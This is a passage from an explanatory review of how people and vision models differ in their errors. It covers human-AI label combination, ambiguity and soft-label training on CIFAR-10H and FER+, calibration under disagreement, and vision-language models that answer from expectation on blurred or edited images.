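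Mayo and colleagues consider CLIP the most human-like of the models because its accuracy depended so little on which collection a photograph came from. But they gave all the models except CLIP further training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 categories. That training would raise the other models' accuracy more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet, which could account for part of the gap between their results on the two collections.

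The researchers also contrast the falling accuracy of models with the nearly stable accuracy of people. In a laboratory test with 12 people and 200 photographs, participants who had 10 seconds to look were almost always right, even on the hardest photographs. But the groups, which were based on minimum viewing time, excluded photographs that most online participants couldn't recognise in 10 seconds, and this ensures fairly high human accuracy at that duration. When people had only a brief glimpse, their accuracy also dropped steeply on the harder photographs.

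The viewing times are approximate. At 17 milliseconds, people in the laboratory were only half as accurate as those online, probably because many home monitors leave a picture visible for longer than intended. At 10 seconds, the laboratory group was about ten points more accurate, perhaps because they had fewer distractions.

A ResNet-50 learned the photographs that people needed longer to recognise later in its training, and settled on an answer for them in later layers. Smaller changes to the pixels were also enough to make it misclassify them. Together, these three measures predicted whether a photograph needed a short, medium or long viewing time with 47.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers found no link between viewing time and existing descriptions of the ImageNet photographs, such as unusual pose or partial view. Why some photographs take longer to recognise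 is therefore still largely unexplained.

### Combining people and networks

If people and networks fail on different pictures, each can correct some of the other's errors. Liu and colleagues first calculated the best possible result of combining them, counting a picture as correct if either the person or the network labeled it correctly. They then tried a rule that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which uses the network's label when confidence is above a threshold and the human label otherwise. The table gives the results for the network with standard training, which was 85.0% accurate on its own.

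| Partner | Ideal judge | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Majority of three people | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Best choice of second network | 92.3% | 87.3% |

Adding a person to a network helped more than adding a second network, because the person's errors overlapped little with the network's. This was true even though people were less accurate than every network in the study. The error consistency calculated from the ideal judge's results is about 0.10 between the network and a person, and about 0.56 between the network and its best partner network.

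A large gain doesn't require people to be especially good at the pictures that networks get wrong. An observer as accurate as the person, but with errors unrelated to the network's, would have added 12.3 points under the ideal judge, compared with the person's 10.9. Even careless answers are useful in this calculation, as long as the carelessness is unrelated to the network's errors. The confidence rule is a more realistic test, though Liu and colleagues chose its threshold of 0.6 by comparing accuracies on the test pictures, which may slightly favour the rule. Three people without a network were 91.0% accurate, a little better than this network with one person.

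*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method that combines human and model judgments to produce a short list of possible labels instead of a single one. The test used 1,200 photographs with four strengths of noise and 32,431 human answers. The combined lists improved on people's own lists and were shorter than the model's own.

A network's confidence also has to suit the person it works with. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) rescaled the confidence of a ResNet-18 and combined its answers with human labels from CIFAR-H, which it had deliberately made less reliable. The scaling that made the network's confidence most accurate on its own did not necessarily give the best combined results.

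As models improve, people have fewer errors to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that in most of its datasets, many of which consist of text questions, only the AI was right far more often than only the person was. In the CIFAR-10 results, adding one person under the confidence rule raised accuracy by 5.1 points for the network that was 85.0% accurate, but by only 2.7 points for the best network, which was 90.0% accurate.

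## Ambiguous images on which people disagree

People may disagree about a picture because it shows too little, or because it supports more than one label. Shrinking a photograph of a cat to 32 by 32 pixels can remove the details that would rule out a dog, and a sharper copy would settle the question. A sharper picture of a face that looks both happy and surprised wouldn't make people agree, because both labels describe what it shows. Votes alone aren't always enough to tell the two cases apart. If ten people split five to five, each may be certain, or all may have guessed between the two labels.

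Measuring disagreement takes many labels per picture, which few collections have. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 online workers to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture. Liu and colleagues used it under the name CIFAR-H to sort pictures by human difficulty. Workers clicked one of ten labels as quickly and accurately as they could, without a time limit. Every 20 trials included an obvious picture as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are small, since people make too few errors on sharp photographs for 50 answers to reveal much disagreement.

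*Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes FER+, a dataset of about 35,000 small grey photographs of faces. Ten people labelled each face with one of eight expressions, such as neutral, happiness, fear or contempt. The researchers had first collected labels for each face only until two people agreed, but the labels were poor. When they took the majority of all ten as the reference, the majority of three people matched it on only 46% of faces, and the majority of seven on just over 80%.

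### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

Geirhos and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly one observer spreads answers over many pictures. The same formula can measure how evenly many people spread their answers over the labels for one picture:

H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i) / log K

Here p(i) is the share of people who chose label i, and K is the number of labels available. Dividing by log K puts the result on a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the votes are split equally among all the labels.

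| Votes for one picture | Entropy |
|---|---|
| FER+, 10 to 0 | 0 |
| FER+, 9 to 1 | 0.16 |
| FER+, 8 to 2 | 0.24 |
| FER+, 5 to 5 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10H, 50 to 1 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10H, 49 to 2 | 0.07 |

An even split between two labels scores only 0.33 because the six other expressions received no votes. The average face in FER+ scores 0.247, about the same as an 8 to 2 vote, and the average picture in CIFAR-10H scores 0.075, about the same as a 49 to 2 vote.

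### Eight models that agree while people divide

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether models are uncertain about the images people disagree on. They fine-tuned eight pretrained CNNs from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) on each dataset with one label per image, using the majority vote for the faces and the original label for CIFAR-10. They then sorted the test images by whether all the people agreed and whether all eight models agreed.

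| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Only the people unanimous | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Only the models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Neither unanimous | 13.9% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi concentrate on the third row, which they call a critical failure because people see ambiguity and would ask for an expert, while the models decide confidently. But the CIFAR-10H workers had to click one of the ten labels whether or not they found a picture ambiguous, so the claim depends on treating any split vote as a sign of ambiguity.

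For CIFAR-10H, that is a very strict standard. Fifty-one people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight models, even if every picture is perfectly clear. Singh and Pakrashi do not correct for this, but a rough calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how much it matters. Suppose that every observer, human or machine, slips independently on 2% of pictures:

chance that 51 people all agree = 0.98^51 ≈ 36%

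chance that 8 models all agree = 0.98^8 ≈ 85%

The reported figures are 35.7% and 83.5%, so a collection with no ambiguous pictures could produce nearly the same rates of unanimity. In such a collection, the models but not the people would be unanimous on about 55% of pictures, slightly more than the 50.4% that Singh and Pakrashi found.

Their results also suggest that many of the divided votes were nearly unanimous. They report that most of the CIFAR-10H pictures with any disagreement have an entropy well below the average of 0.075, which usually means a single dissenting vote. If one of 51 people dissents, eight of them picked at random would still be unanimous 84% of the time. A fairer comparison would draw eight human votes per picture and count how often they all agree.

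Random slips explain only part of the disagreement among people. Slips at a rate of 2%, scattered over the nine wrong labels, would give an average entropy of about 0.042, little more than half the real figure. People's second choices instead fall into sensible pairs, such as cat with dog and deer with horse. Peterson and colleagues also found that about 30% of the pictures account for most of the human uncertainty. The models split on 21.6% of the pictures that divided people, compared with 7.2% of those on which people were unanimous. Random slips could not produce that link, because they don't depend on the picture.

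The faces allow a fairer comparison, with at most ten people against eight models. People were unanimous on 28.0% of faces and the models on 56.3%. If ten people each erred independently 12% of the time, they would be unanimous on 28% of faces, and eight observers with the same error rate would be unanimous on about 36%. The difference in the number of observers therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Even allowing for it, the models agreed with one another more than people did, as expected of networks trained on the same faces and the same majority votes.

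### Whether models are less certain when people disagree

Correlations are better evidence than counts of unanimous votes, because one stray click can break unanimity but changes the entropy only slightly. For single models, the rank correlation between uncertainty and human entropy ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight models' predictions raised it to 0.363 and 0.572. Measuring disagreement among the models' votes gave lower correlations, 0.315 and 0.421, because that measure is zero whenever all eight agree, even with low confidence.

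*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* found similarly weak correlations in 2025, of at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on a set of ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-N, which has three labels per picture, the correlation was practically zero. With so few labels, one careless worker can create disagreement about a clear picture, which no model could predict.

The same problem affects the other collections to a lesser degree. On CIFAR-10H, about a third of the pictures tie at zero entropy, and many of the rest differ only by a vote or two that may be accidental. Even a model that measured each picture's ambiguity perfectly would fall short of a correlation of 1. Splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the two sets of entropies would show how high a model could realistically score. Singh and Pakrashi do not report this ceiling, so it is hard to say whether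 0.36 is a third of what is possible or well over half.

Singh and Pakrashi also argue that a confidence threshold does little to filter out ambiguous pictures. They set aside the pictures on which the models' average confidence was above 0.95. These made up 84.0% of CIFAR-10H and 49.1% of FER+, and average human entropy was still 0.057 and 0.156. But their figures also imply the averages for the pictures below the threshold, which they don't give:

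| Average human entropy | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Confidence of 0.95 or less (calculated) | about 0.17 | about 0.33 |

On average, the models had high confidence on faces where people's votes split about 9 to 1, and low confidence where they split about 5 to 5. Confidence therefore gives some information about ambiguity, but it is a poor filter for individual pictures because they vary widely around these averages. Some faces that divided people sharply will be among those the models were sure of.

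### Training on the full spread of human labels

A network that learns from one label per picture has no reason to hesitate over an ambiguous one. Training normally minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is lowest when that probability is 100%. Peterson and colleagues replaced the single label with the shares of human votes, known as soft labels:

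loss = −Σ p_human(i) · log p_network(i)

This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the human shares. Take an invented picture that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog:

| Network's answer | Loss with "cat" as the only label | Loss with the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The single label penalises the answer that matches people, while the soft label penalises the overconfident one.

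Peterson and colleagues trained eight CNN designs from scratch on 9,000 CIFAR-10H pictures at a time, with either hard or soft labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on more distant pictures, such as gazelles that the network had to call deer. The soft labels affected confidence more than accuracy. Networks trained on them were far less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

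In a second experiment, the researchers first trained the networks on the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training pictures, then compared several ways of continuing the training. The table shows the average results of the eight networks on held-out pictures. Because people disagree, the loss can't fall below the entropy of their votes, which is about 0.17 in these units.

| Further training | Loss against human votes |
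|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Single correct labels | 0.53 |
| Blends of two pictures and their labels (mixup) | 0.45 |
| Average human votes for the category | 0.39 |
| Human votes for each picture | 0.31 |

Peterson and colleagues stress that votes for individual pictures worked best. But in the fourth row, every cat picture had the same soft label, and this alone produced about two thirds of the improvement over single labels. Much of the resemblance to human uncertainty evidently requires only the information that people confuse cats with dogs, not which cat pictures they confuse.

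The paper's claim that soft labels protect against adversarial changes to the image is less well supported. Under a simple attack, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks, but accuracy stayed the same or fell for the other three. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on single labels and 1% for those trained on human votes.

Barsoum and colleagues had already tried the idea on faces. Networks trained on all ten votes for each face were over one percentage point more accurate than networks trained on the majority label, even though they scored both against the majority label. Drawing one of the ten votes at random each time a face appeared in training worked just as well, and Peterson and colleagues found the same for CIFAR-10H.

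Collecting new votes can also correct wrong labels, so a model trained on them may improve for that reason rather than because of the spread of votes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these effects. They had 480 people judge handwritten digits and blends of two digits, with about six people per picture. For each of the ten digits, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", so the labels recorded each person's own doubt as well as disagreement between people. They trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the full spread of votes.

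On handwritten digits that divided people, correcting the labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points, and using the full spread of votes instead of the majority label added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. On the blends, correction added 0.7 to 4.4 points and the full spread another 4.4 to 6.3. The networks' probabilities also came much closer to the human votes on divided pictures, while the most capable network gained almost nothing on unanimous ones. Six labels per picture were enough to produce the benefit. The networks were tiny and the pictures simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs.

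The blends came with soft labels from another model, and these were a poor substitute for human votes. People's majority choice differed from the model's on about a third of the pictures. On blends that divided people, networks trained on the model's labels scored 77% to 88% against those labels but only 54% to 56% against the human majority.

### Calibration when there is no single right answer

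A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual way to correct an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A larger T makes every answer less confident without changing the model's first choice. Researchers choose T using a separate set of pictures, which normally have one label each.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, point out that this makes T too small when people disagree. If 70% of people call a picture a cat, "cat" is always right when scored against the majority label, so the best confidence is 100%. But a randomly chosen person would say "cat" only 70% of the time. They therefore measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, against labels drawn at random from the human votes.

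For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the error was 4.97% before any correction. Temperature scaling with majority labels set the temperature T to 2.03 and reduced the error to 4.29%. With the full human votes, T rose to 3.18 and the error fell to 1.51%. One randomly drawn vote per picture did equally well because the method estimates a single number from 5,000 pictures, so random variation in the votes averages out.

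*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) is compatible with Tao and colleagues' paper, although the effect it reports on the same collection looks much smaller. Choosing T with human votes instead of single labels improved the Brier score, the summed squared difference between human and model probabilities, by 0.002 to 0.003. The Brier score of Tao and colleagues' ResNet-50 also improved by 0.002, from 0.112 to 0.110. These gains are small because squaring shrinks small gaps in confidence and because people disagree little about most CIFAR-10H pictures. On sentence pairs chosen because people disagree about them, three language models improved by 0.045 to 0.134.

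A model can be well calibrated on average without recognising which pictures are ambiguous. Suppose people agree completely on 90 of 100 pictures and split 60 to 40 on the other ten. A model that always picks the majority label with 96% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because a randomly chosen person agrees with it 96% of the time. Yet it is as confident about the ten ambiguous pictures as about the other 90. Tao and colleagues' results include a real example. One of their methods uses no information about disagreement and softens every label by the same amount, based on the model's own average confidence. It cut the ResNet-50's error to 1.57%, almost as low as the human votes did.

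### Confident agreement and shortcuts

Eight models can confidently agree on a picture that divides people. Singh and Pakrashi call this the expected result of training on single labels, which contain no sign of ambiguity, and do not claim that the models share a shortcut. Even a network that used the same evidence as people, such as the shape of an animal's ears, would learn to answer "cat" with near certainty if every such picture in training had only that label.

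The models were also nearly always right, mislabeling eight of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H pictures on which they were unanimous and people were not. Many of the 5,044 were probably clear pictures on which someone voted carelessly. On the difficult ones, the models may have picked up real details that people missed, or used a cue such as the background. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because such a cue would also work on CIFAR-10's test pictures. Changing the background while keeping the animal would be a better test.

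Training the same networks on human votes would rule out single labels as an explanation for their confidence. If the networks still agreed confidently on pictures that clearly divide people, it would be more likely that they use different evidence from people. If they instead showed doubts similar to people's, that wouldn't prove they look at the same parts of the picture, because the experiment with average votes per category showed that a network can come much closer to human uncertainty just by learning which categories people confuse.

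The 103 faces to which all eight models gave the same label and the human majority gave another are the most promising place to look for a shared shortcut. In some of these cases the human vote may simply have been close, and ten different people might have voted the other way. Scarce training examples are another possible cause. Barsoum and colleagues' best network called 54% of contemptuous faces neutral and recognised only 4% of them, which they attribute to the small number of such faces in training. If all eight models chose an expression that none of the ten people chose, neither a close vote nor human ambiguity could explain the answer. Altering parts of such a face could show what the models relied on.

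## Vision-language models that keep their answers when the image is blurred

A VLM that answers questions in words usually combines an image encoder with a language model, which produces an answer from the encoder's output and the question. The language model has learned from text that birds have two legs, so it can correctly answer how many legs an ostrich has without using the picture.

Training on pictures does little to discourage models from answering from memory. For example, nearly every photographed ostrich has two legs, so a model gets the same answer whether it counts them or recalls the usual number. Researchers can test which it is doing by removing the detail needed for counting or by changing the number of legs in the image.

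### Answers that survive seven levels of blur

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three open models on 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks, which range from everyday scenes to diagrams and college subjects. Each model answered every question with the sharp picture and then with seven increasingly blurred versions. At the strongest blur, the outlines of objects were no longer visible.

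An answer counted as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level of blur. In the paper's example, a model answers A to the first three pictures, then C, C, A, C and A. This counts as changed because the fourth answer differs from the first, even though the last one matches it. The rule is meant to exclude matches that happen by chance. On a yes/no question, random guesses would match the first answer on any one blurred picture half the time, but on all seven only once in 128 times.

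However, the models always gave their most probable answer rather than a random guess. Heavily blurred pictures look much alike, so a model with a standard answer for unreadable pictures would repeat it at each of the stronger blur levels.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sharp pictures | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy at the strongest blur | 37.2% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
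| Accuracy without any picture | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| Answers unchanged at every level | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

The accuracies are calculated over all the questions pooled together, while the last row is an average over the benchmarks. At the strongest blur, the models did about as well as they did with no picture. LLaVA kept the most answers and lost the least accuracy, but it also had the least to lose. Zhou and colleagues point out that a small loss under blur can mean that a model made little use of the detail in the clear image.

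### Why the unchanged answers were nearly always right

RePOPE, one of the twelve benchmarks, tests whether models can tell if a particular object is in a photograph. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% on sharp pictures to 56.8% at the strongest blur. About half of all answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The paper's text does not specify which of the three models these figures describe.

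If an answer is the same on the blurred picture as on the sharp one, it is right on both or wrong on both, so blur can't lower accuracy on these questions. The 93.3% is therefore also the accuracy on sharp pictures for this half of the questions, almost the same as the 92.7% for all of them. The group excludes any answer that blur turned from right to wrong. If the group is exactly half of the questions, accuracy on the other half must have fallen from about 92% to 20%.

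Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that selection can raise the figure. They still take it as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that do not respond to lost detail. But a model that relies fully on the picture could produce nearly the same numbers. Imagine 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present. The model is right on 93% of each half when the pictures are sharp, and answers "no" whenever blur hides everything:

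| | Sharp pictures | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 93% correct | 50% correct |
| 500 questions with unchanged answers | 93% correct | 93% correct |
| 500 questions with changed answers | 93% correct | 7% correct |

Some of the unchanged answers may have been "no" from the start. A model asked whether there is a dog can reasonably say "no" when none is visible, and giving the same answer after blurring doesn't mean it ignored the sharp picture. The paper doesn't report how many of the unchanged answers were "no", so it is unclear how much of the RePOPE result this explains.

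Some unchanged answers seem to come from general knowledge. When asked what some cows were eating, the larger Qwen model answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grain. Its explanations shifted from what the picture supposedly showed to what cows usually eat. However, this is a single example, and a model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached an answer.

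### Pictures that contradict what is usual

Edited pictures are better evidence because the usual answer is wrong for them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator draw well-known animals and then add a leg to each. They discarded unclear results by hand, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe.

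Five leading models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original subjects correctly, but averaged only 17.05% accuracy on the edited pictures. In 75.70% of their responses to the edited pictures, they gave the answer that was right for the original subject. Other errors made up only about 7% of responses, whereas ordinary miscounting would have produced a wider spread of numbers.

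Knowledge of the subject seems to have contributed. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 percentage points, while masking the background raised it by 21 points. Expectations can also come from the picture itself. In grids the researchers invented, the models often overlooked the one cell that broke the pattern of its neighbours.

Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs from this collection, each with a normal picture, an edited one, and the same question for both. The smaller Qwen model was right on 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same number for the edited picture. Rewording the question made little difference. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also reports that errors on edited pictures often follow expectations, especially in questions about counting and fashion.

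Such tests need careful screening, because image generators have trouble with unusual pictures too. If the generator fails to add a third leg, "two" is the right answer. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) accepted only 110 of 302 edited counting pictures (36.4%), compared with about 90% of those in which only a colour or shape had changed.

### The correct count inside the network

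A model that says a three-legged ostrich has two legs may have failed to detect the extra leg, or may have detected it and answered "two" anyway. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues examined the layers of the language model, each of which revises the numbers it receives from the layer before. For each layer, they trained a small separate network, called a probe, to use these numbers to predict a count between one and nine. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs for which the model had given the correct count.

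Among edited pictures for which the model had given the usual count, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 62.5% for the larger one. Later layers assigned a higher probability to the usual count. In roughly half of the failures, the information needed to answer correctly had apparently reached the language model.

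These percentages may be somewhat too high. A case qualified if the correct count exceeded 50% at any suitable layer, and with dozens of layers, some cases will qualify by chance. The paper doesn't report how often an unrelated wrong number passed the same test, which would have shown how common this is. A probe can also extract information that the model never uses.

A further experiment tested whether the model used it. The researchers ran the smaller Qwen model on the normal picture, but replaced the numbers at one layer with those from the edited picture. They made the swap only at the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. Then they measured how the swap changed the model's preference for the edited count:

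margin = raw score for the edited count − raw score for the usual count

Swaps in the earlier and middle layers barely changed the margin. The effect rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, mostly in the attention step, and reached 0.301 at the last layer.

A swap at the last layer exactly reproduces the model's response to the edited picture, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the edit on the margin. Because raw scores are logarithmic, the edit raised the odds of the edited count over the usual one by a factor of only e^0.301, or about 1.35. This is far too little to overturn a strong preference for the usual count.

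The weak effect of earlier swaps is harder to interpret because they changed only one position, and later layers could still use the normal picture through all the others. The experiment therefore shows that late layers determine the answer, but not that the model discards the count it formed earlier.

### The missing comparison with people

Zhou and colleagues tested no human participants, so their study shows that three models rely on expectation but not that people would do better. Someone glancing at a familiar flag might also miss an extra stripe, and someone who had to answer a question about an unreadable picture would also give the likely answer. The people who screened the edited pictures could see the extra legs, but they were looking for them.

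A fair comparison would show people the same pictures and questions without a warning, once for a fraction of a second and once without a time limit. If people also answered "two" after a glance but "three" after a longer look, a model's error would resemble a hasty human one. People would probably count five clearly visible legs correctly given time, but this is an untested assumption.

### Shared errors on silhouettes

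Some studies of stronger models include human answers. Older VLMs made comparatively human-like errors on distorted pictures and relied on shape more often than most CNNs do, but those findings may not hold for models released in 2026. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models (15 image encoders, 7 open VLMs and 23 commercial models) with people on four tasks that involve perceptual grouping, the way people organise separate marks into wholes. All the human data came from earlier studies.

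In the main task, the models identified 80 black silhouettes from the shape and texture experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, using the same sixteen categories. Ten people had already classified the silhouettes. The table shows some of the results, with error consistency measured against these people's answers.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 (human ceiling) |
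| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, and four of them reached the human ceiling (κ = 0.489). The other 30 reached a median of 78% of that ceiling. Differences in accuracy probably don't explain this shortfall, because κ can reach about 0.62 for two observers who are 72% and 85% accurate.

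The more accurate models made slightly more human-like errors on the whole, although the title suggests the opposite. Accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38 across the models, so accuracy is a poor guide to which errors a model makes.

With only 80 silhouettes, the differences between individual models are also uncertain. Only about a dozen of the 34 models have a 95% interval entirely above the average human accuracy. Simulations by Klein and colleagues imply that intervals for κ are more than 0.4 wide with so few images. The drop in κ from 0.589 to 0.329 between two versions of Claude Opus may therefore be weak evidence that the models differ.

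A larger gap appeared when models had to choose the odd one out among three photographed objects. The test had 500 sets, and the target was the choice that most people had made. When researchers collected human choices again, the majority choice was the same 86.3% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the majority on 56.2% of the sets. Always naming the same position would have scored 39%, and none of the seven open VLMs did better than that. The question has no objectively correct answer. Among a banana, a lemon and a tennis ball, for example, the odd one out could be the banana because of its shape or the tennis ball because it is not a fruit. A low score therefore reflects different standards of similarity more than an inability to recognise the objects.

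The other two tasks used colours from charts. In 120 sets of three colours, the best model agreed with people on the odd one out 76.7% of the time, compared with 35% for always naming the same position. The task of counting coloured groups in a scatterplot didn't include individual human answers, only a published estimate that people can distinguish about 6 to 12 colours. It therefore provides little evidence about whether models and people make the same mistakes.

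### Predicting the effect of blur

A model that falls back on the usual answer would do less harm if it could indicate in advance when this is likely. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open and 6 commercial models (the latter including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to predict their own accuracy. Each prompt showed three example questions with pictures at one level of damage, and asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer correctly. They varied resolution, blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise, then compared the predicted drops in accuracy with the actual ones.

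Of the 25 open models in the blur analysis, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 predicted too large a loss. Many predicted zero accuracy at the strongest blur, whereas real accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. This error is smaller than it looks, because a prediction of zero correctly reflects the model's inability to read the pictures and leaves out only lucky guesses. Yet when models receive a blurred picture with an ordinary question, they often answer anyway, as the three models in the blur experiment did.

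The models underestimated other difficulties. Every open model predicted too small a loss of accuracy when there were more objects to count, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. In every condition, the average loss of the other models predicted nearly every model's loss better than the model's own prediction did. On blur, compression, occlusion and noise, the errors in GPT-6.1 Terra's and Claude Sonnet 5.5's own predictions were only 2 and 3 percentage points larger than the errors from using that average. For the open models, the difference averaged 15 points.

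The probability that a model assigns to its answers may be a better guide to how much accuracy it will lose at lower resolution than its own prediction of that loss. Kim and Moon tested this for 16 models, after removing the difficulty that all models share. The remaining differences in accuracy loss correlated at 0.23 with answer probability (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36) and at 0.13 with the stated predictions (−0.07 to 0.32). Both correlations are weak, and their intervals overlap. The main experiments had no human comparison, so the study doesn't show whether people would predict their own losses any better.

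### Describing complex scenes

Models seem much more like people when they describe scenes. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 pictures. Half were ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, and half were film stills of complicated social situations, such as a boy yelping as a nurse gives him an injection.

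Twenty people described each picture in a sentence, and 50 others voted for the best descriptions. The researchers judged the models' descriptions and the remaining human ones by their similarity to the winner. To measure similarity, they had a language model convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists.

On the film stills, the four older models scored below the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer ones, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the highest-ranked human descriptions. The newer models did about as well on 100 other pictures that had never been online, so memory of famous films can't explain the result. They also rarely missed, misnamed or invented objects.

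This result is compatible with the failures on edited pictures. A film still usually shows people behaving in ways that make sense, so expectations about injections and nurses help a model describe it. The instructions encouraged the newer models to rely on such expectations by asking for their "best guess of what might be happening". The same kind of expectation leads to errors when a picture shows an ostrich with three legs. Small mistakes may also barely lower the similarity score, because a description with one wrong detail can still have nearly the same meaning.

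Murlidaran and Eckstein also tested whether people and models depended on the same parts of a picture. They covered a third of each picture at a time, collected new descriptions and measured how much each mask changed the descriptions. They counted an error when a model's pattern of changes correlated with the human pattern much less than people's patterns correlated with one another. This was the only kind of error that remained common in the newer models.

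Each of these correlations rests on just three values, one per mask, so a small change in one description could reverse it. On the COCO photographs, all nine models had nearly the same error rate, although the newer ones wrote much better descriptions. The difference from people may have persisted since 2017, or the measure may be mostly noise. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind, in which 227 people described 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions of them. It also reports a gap between people and models, so noise is less likely to explain the whole difference.
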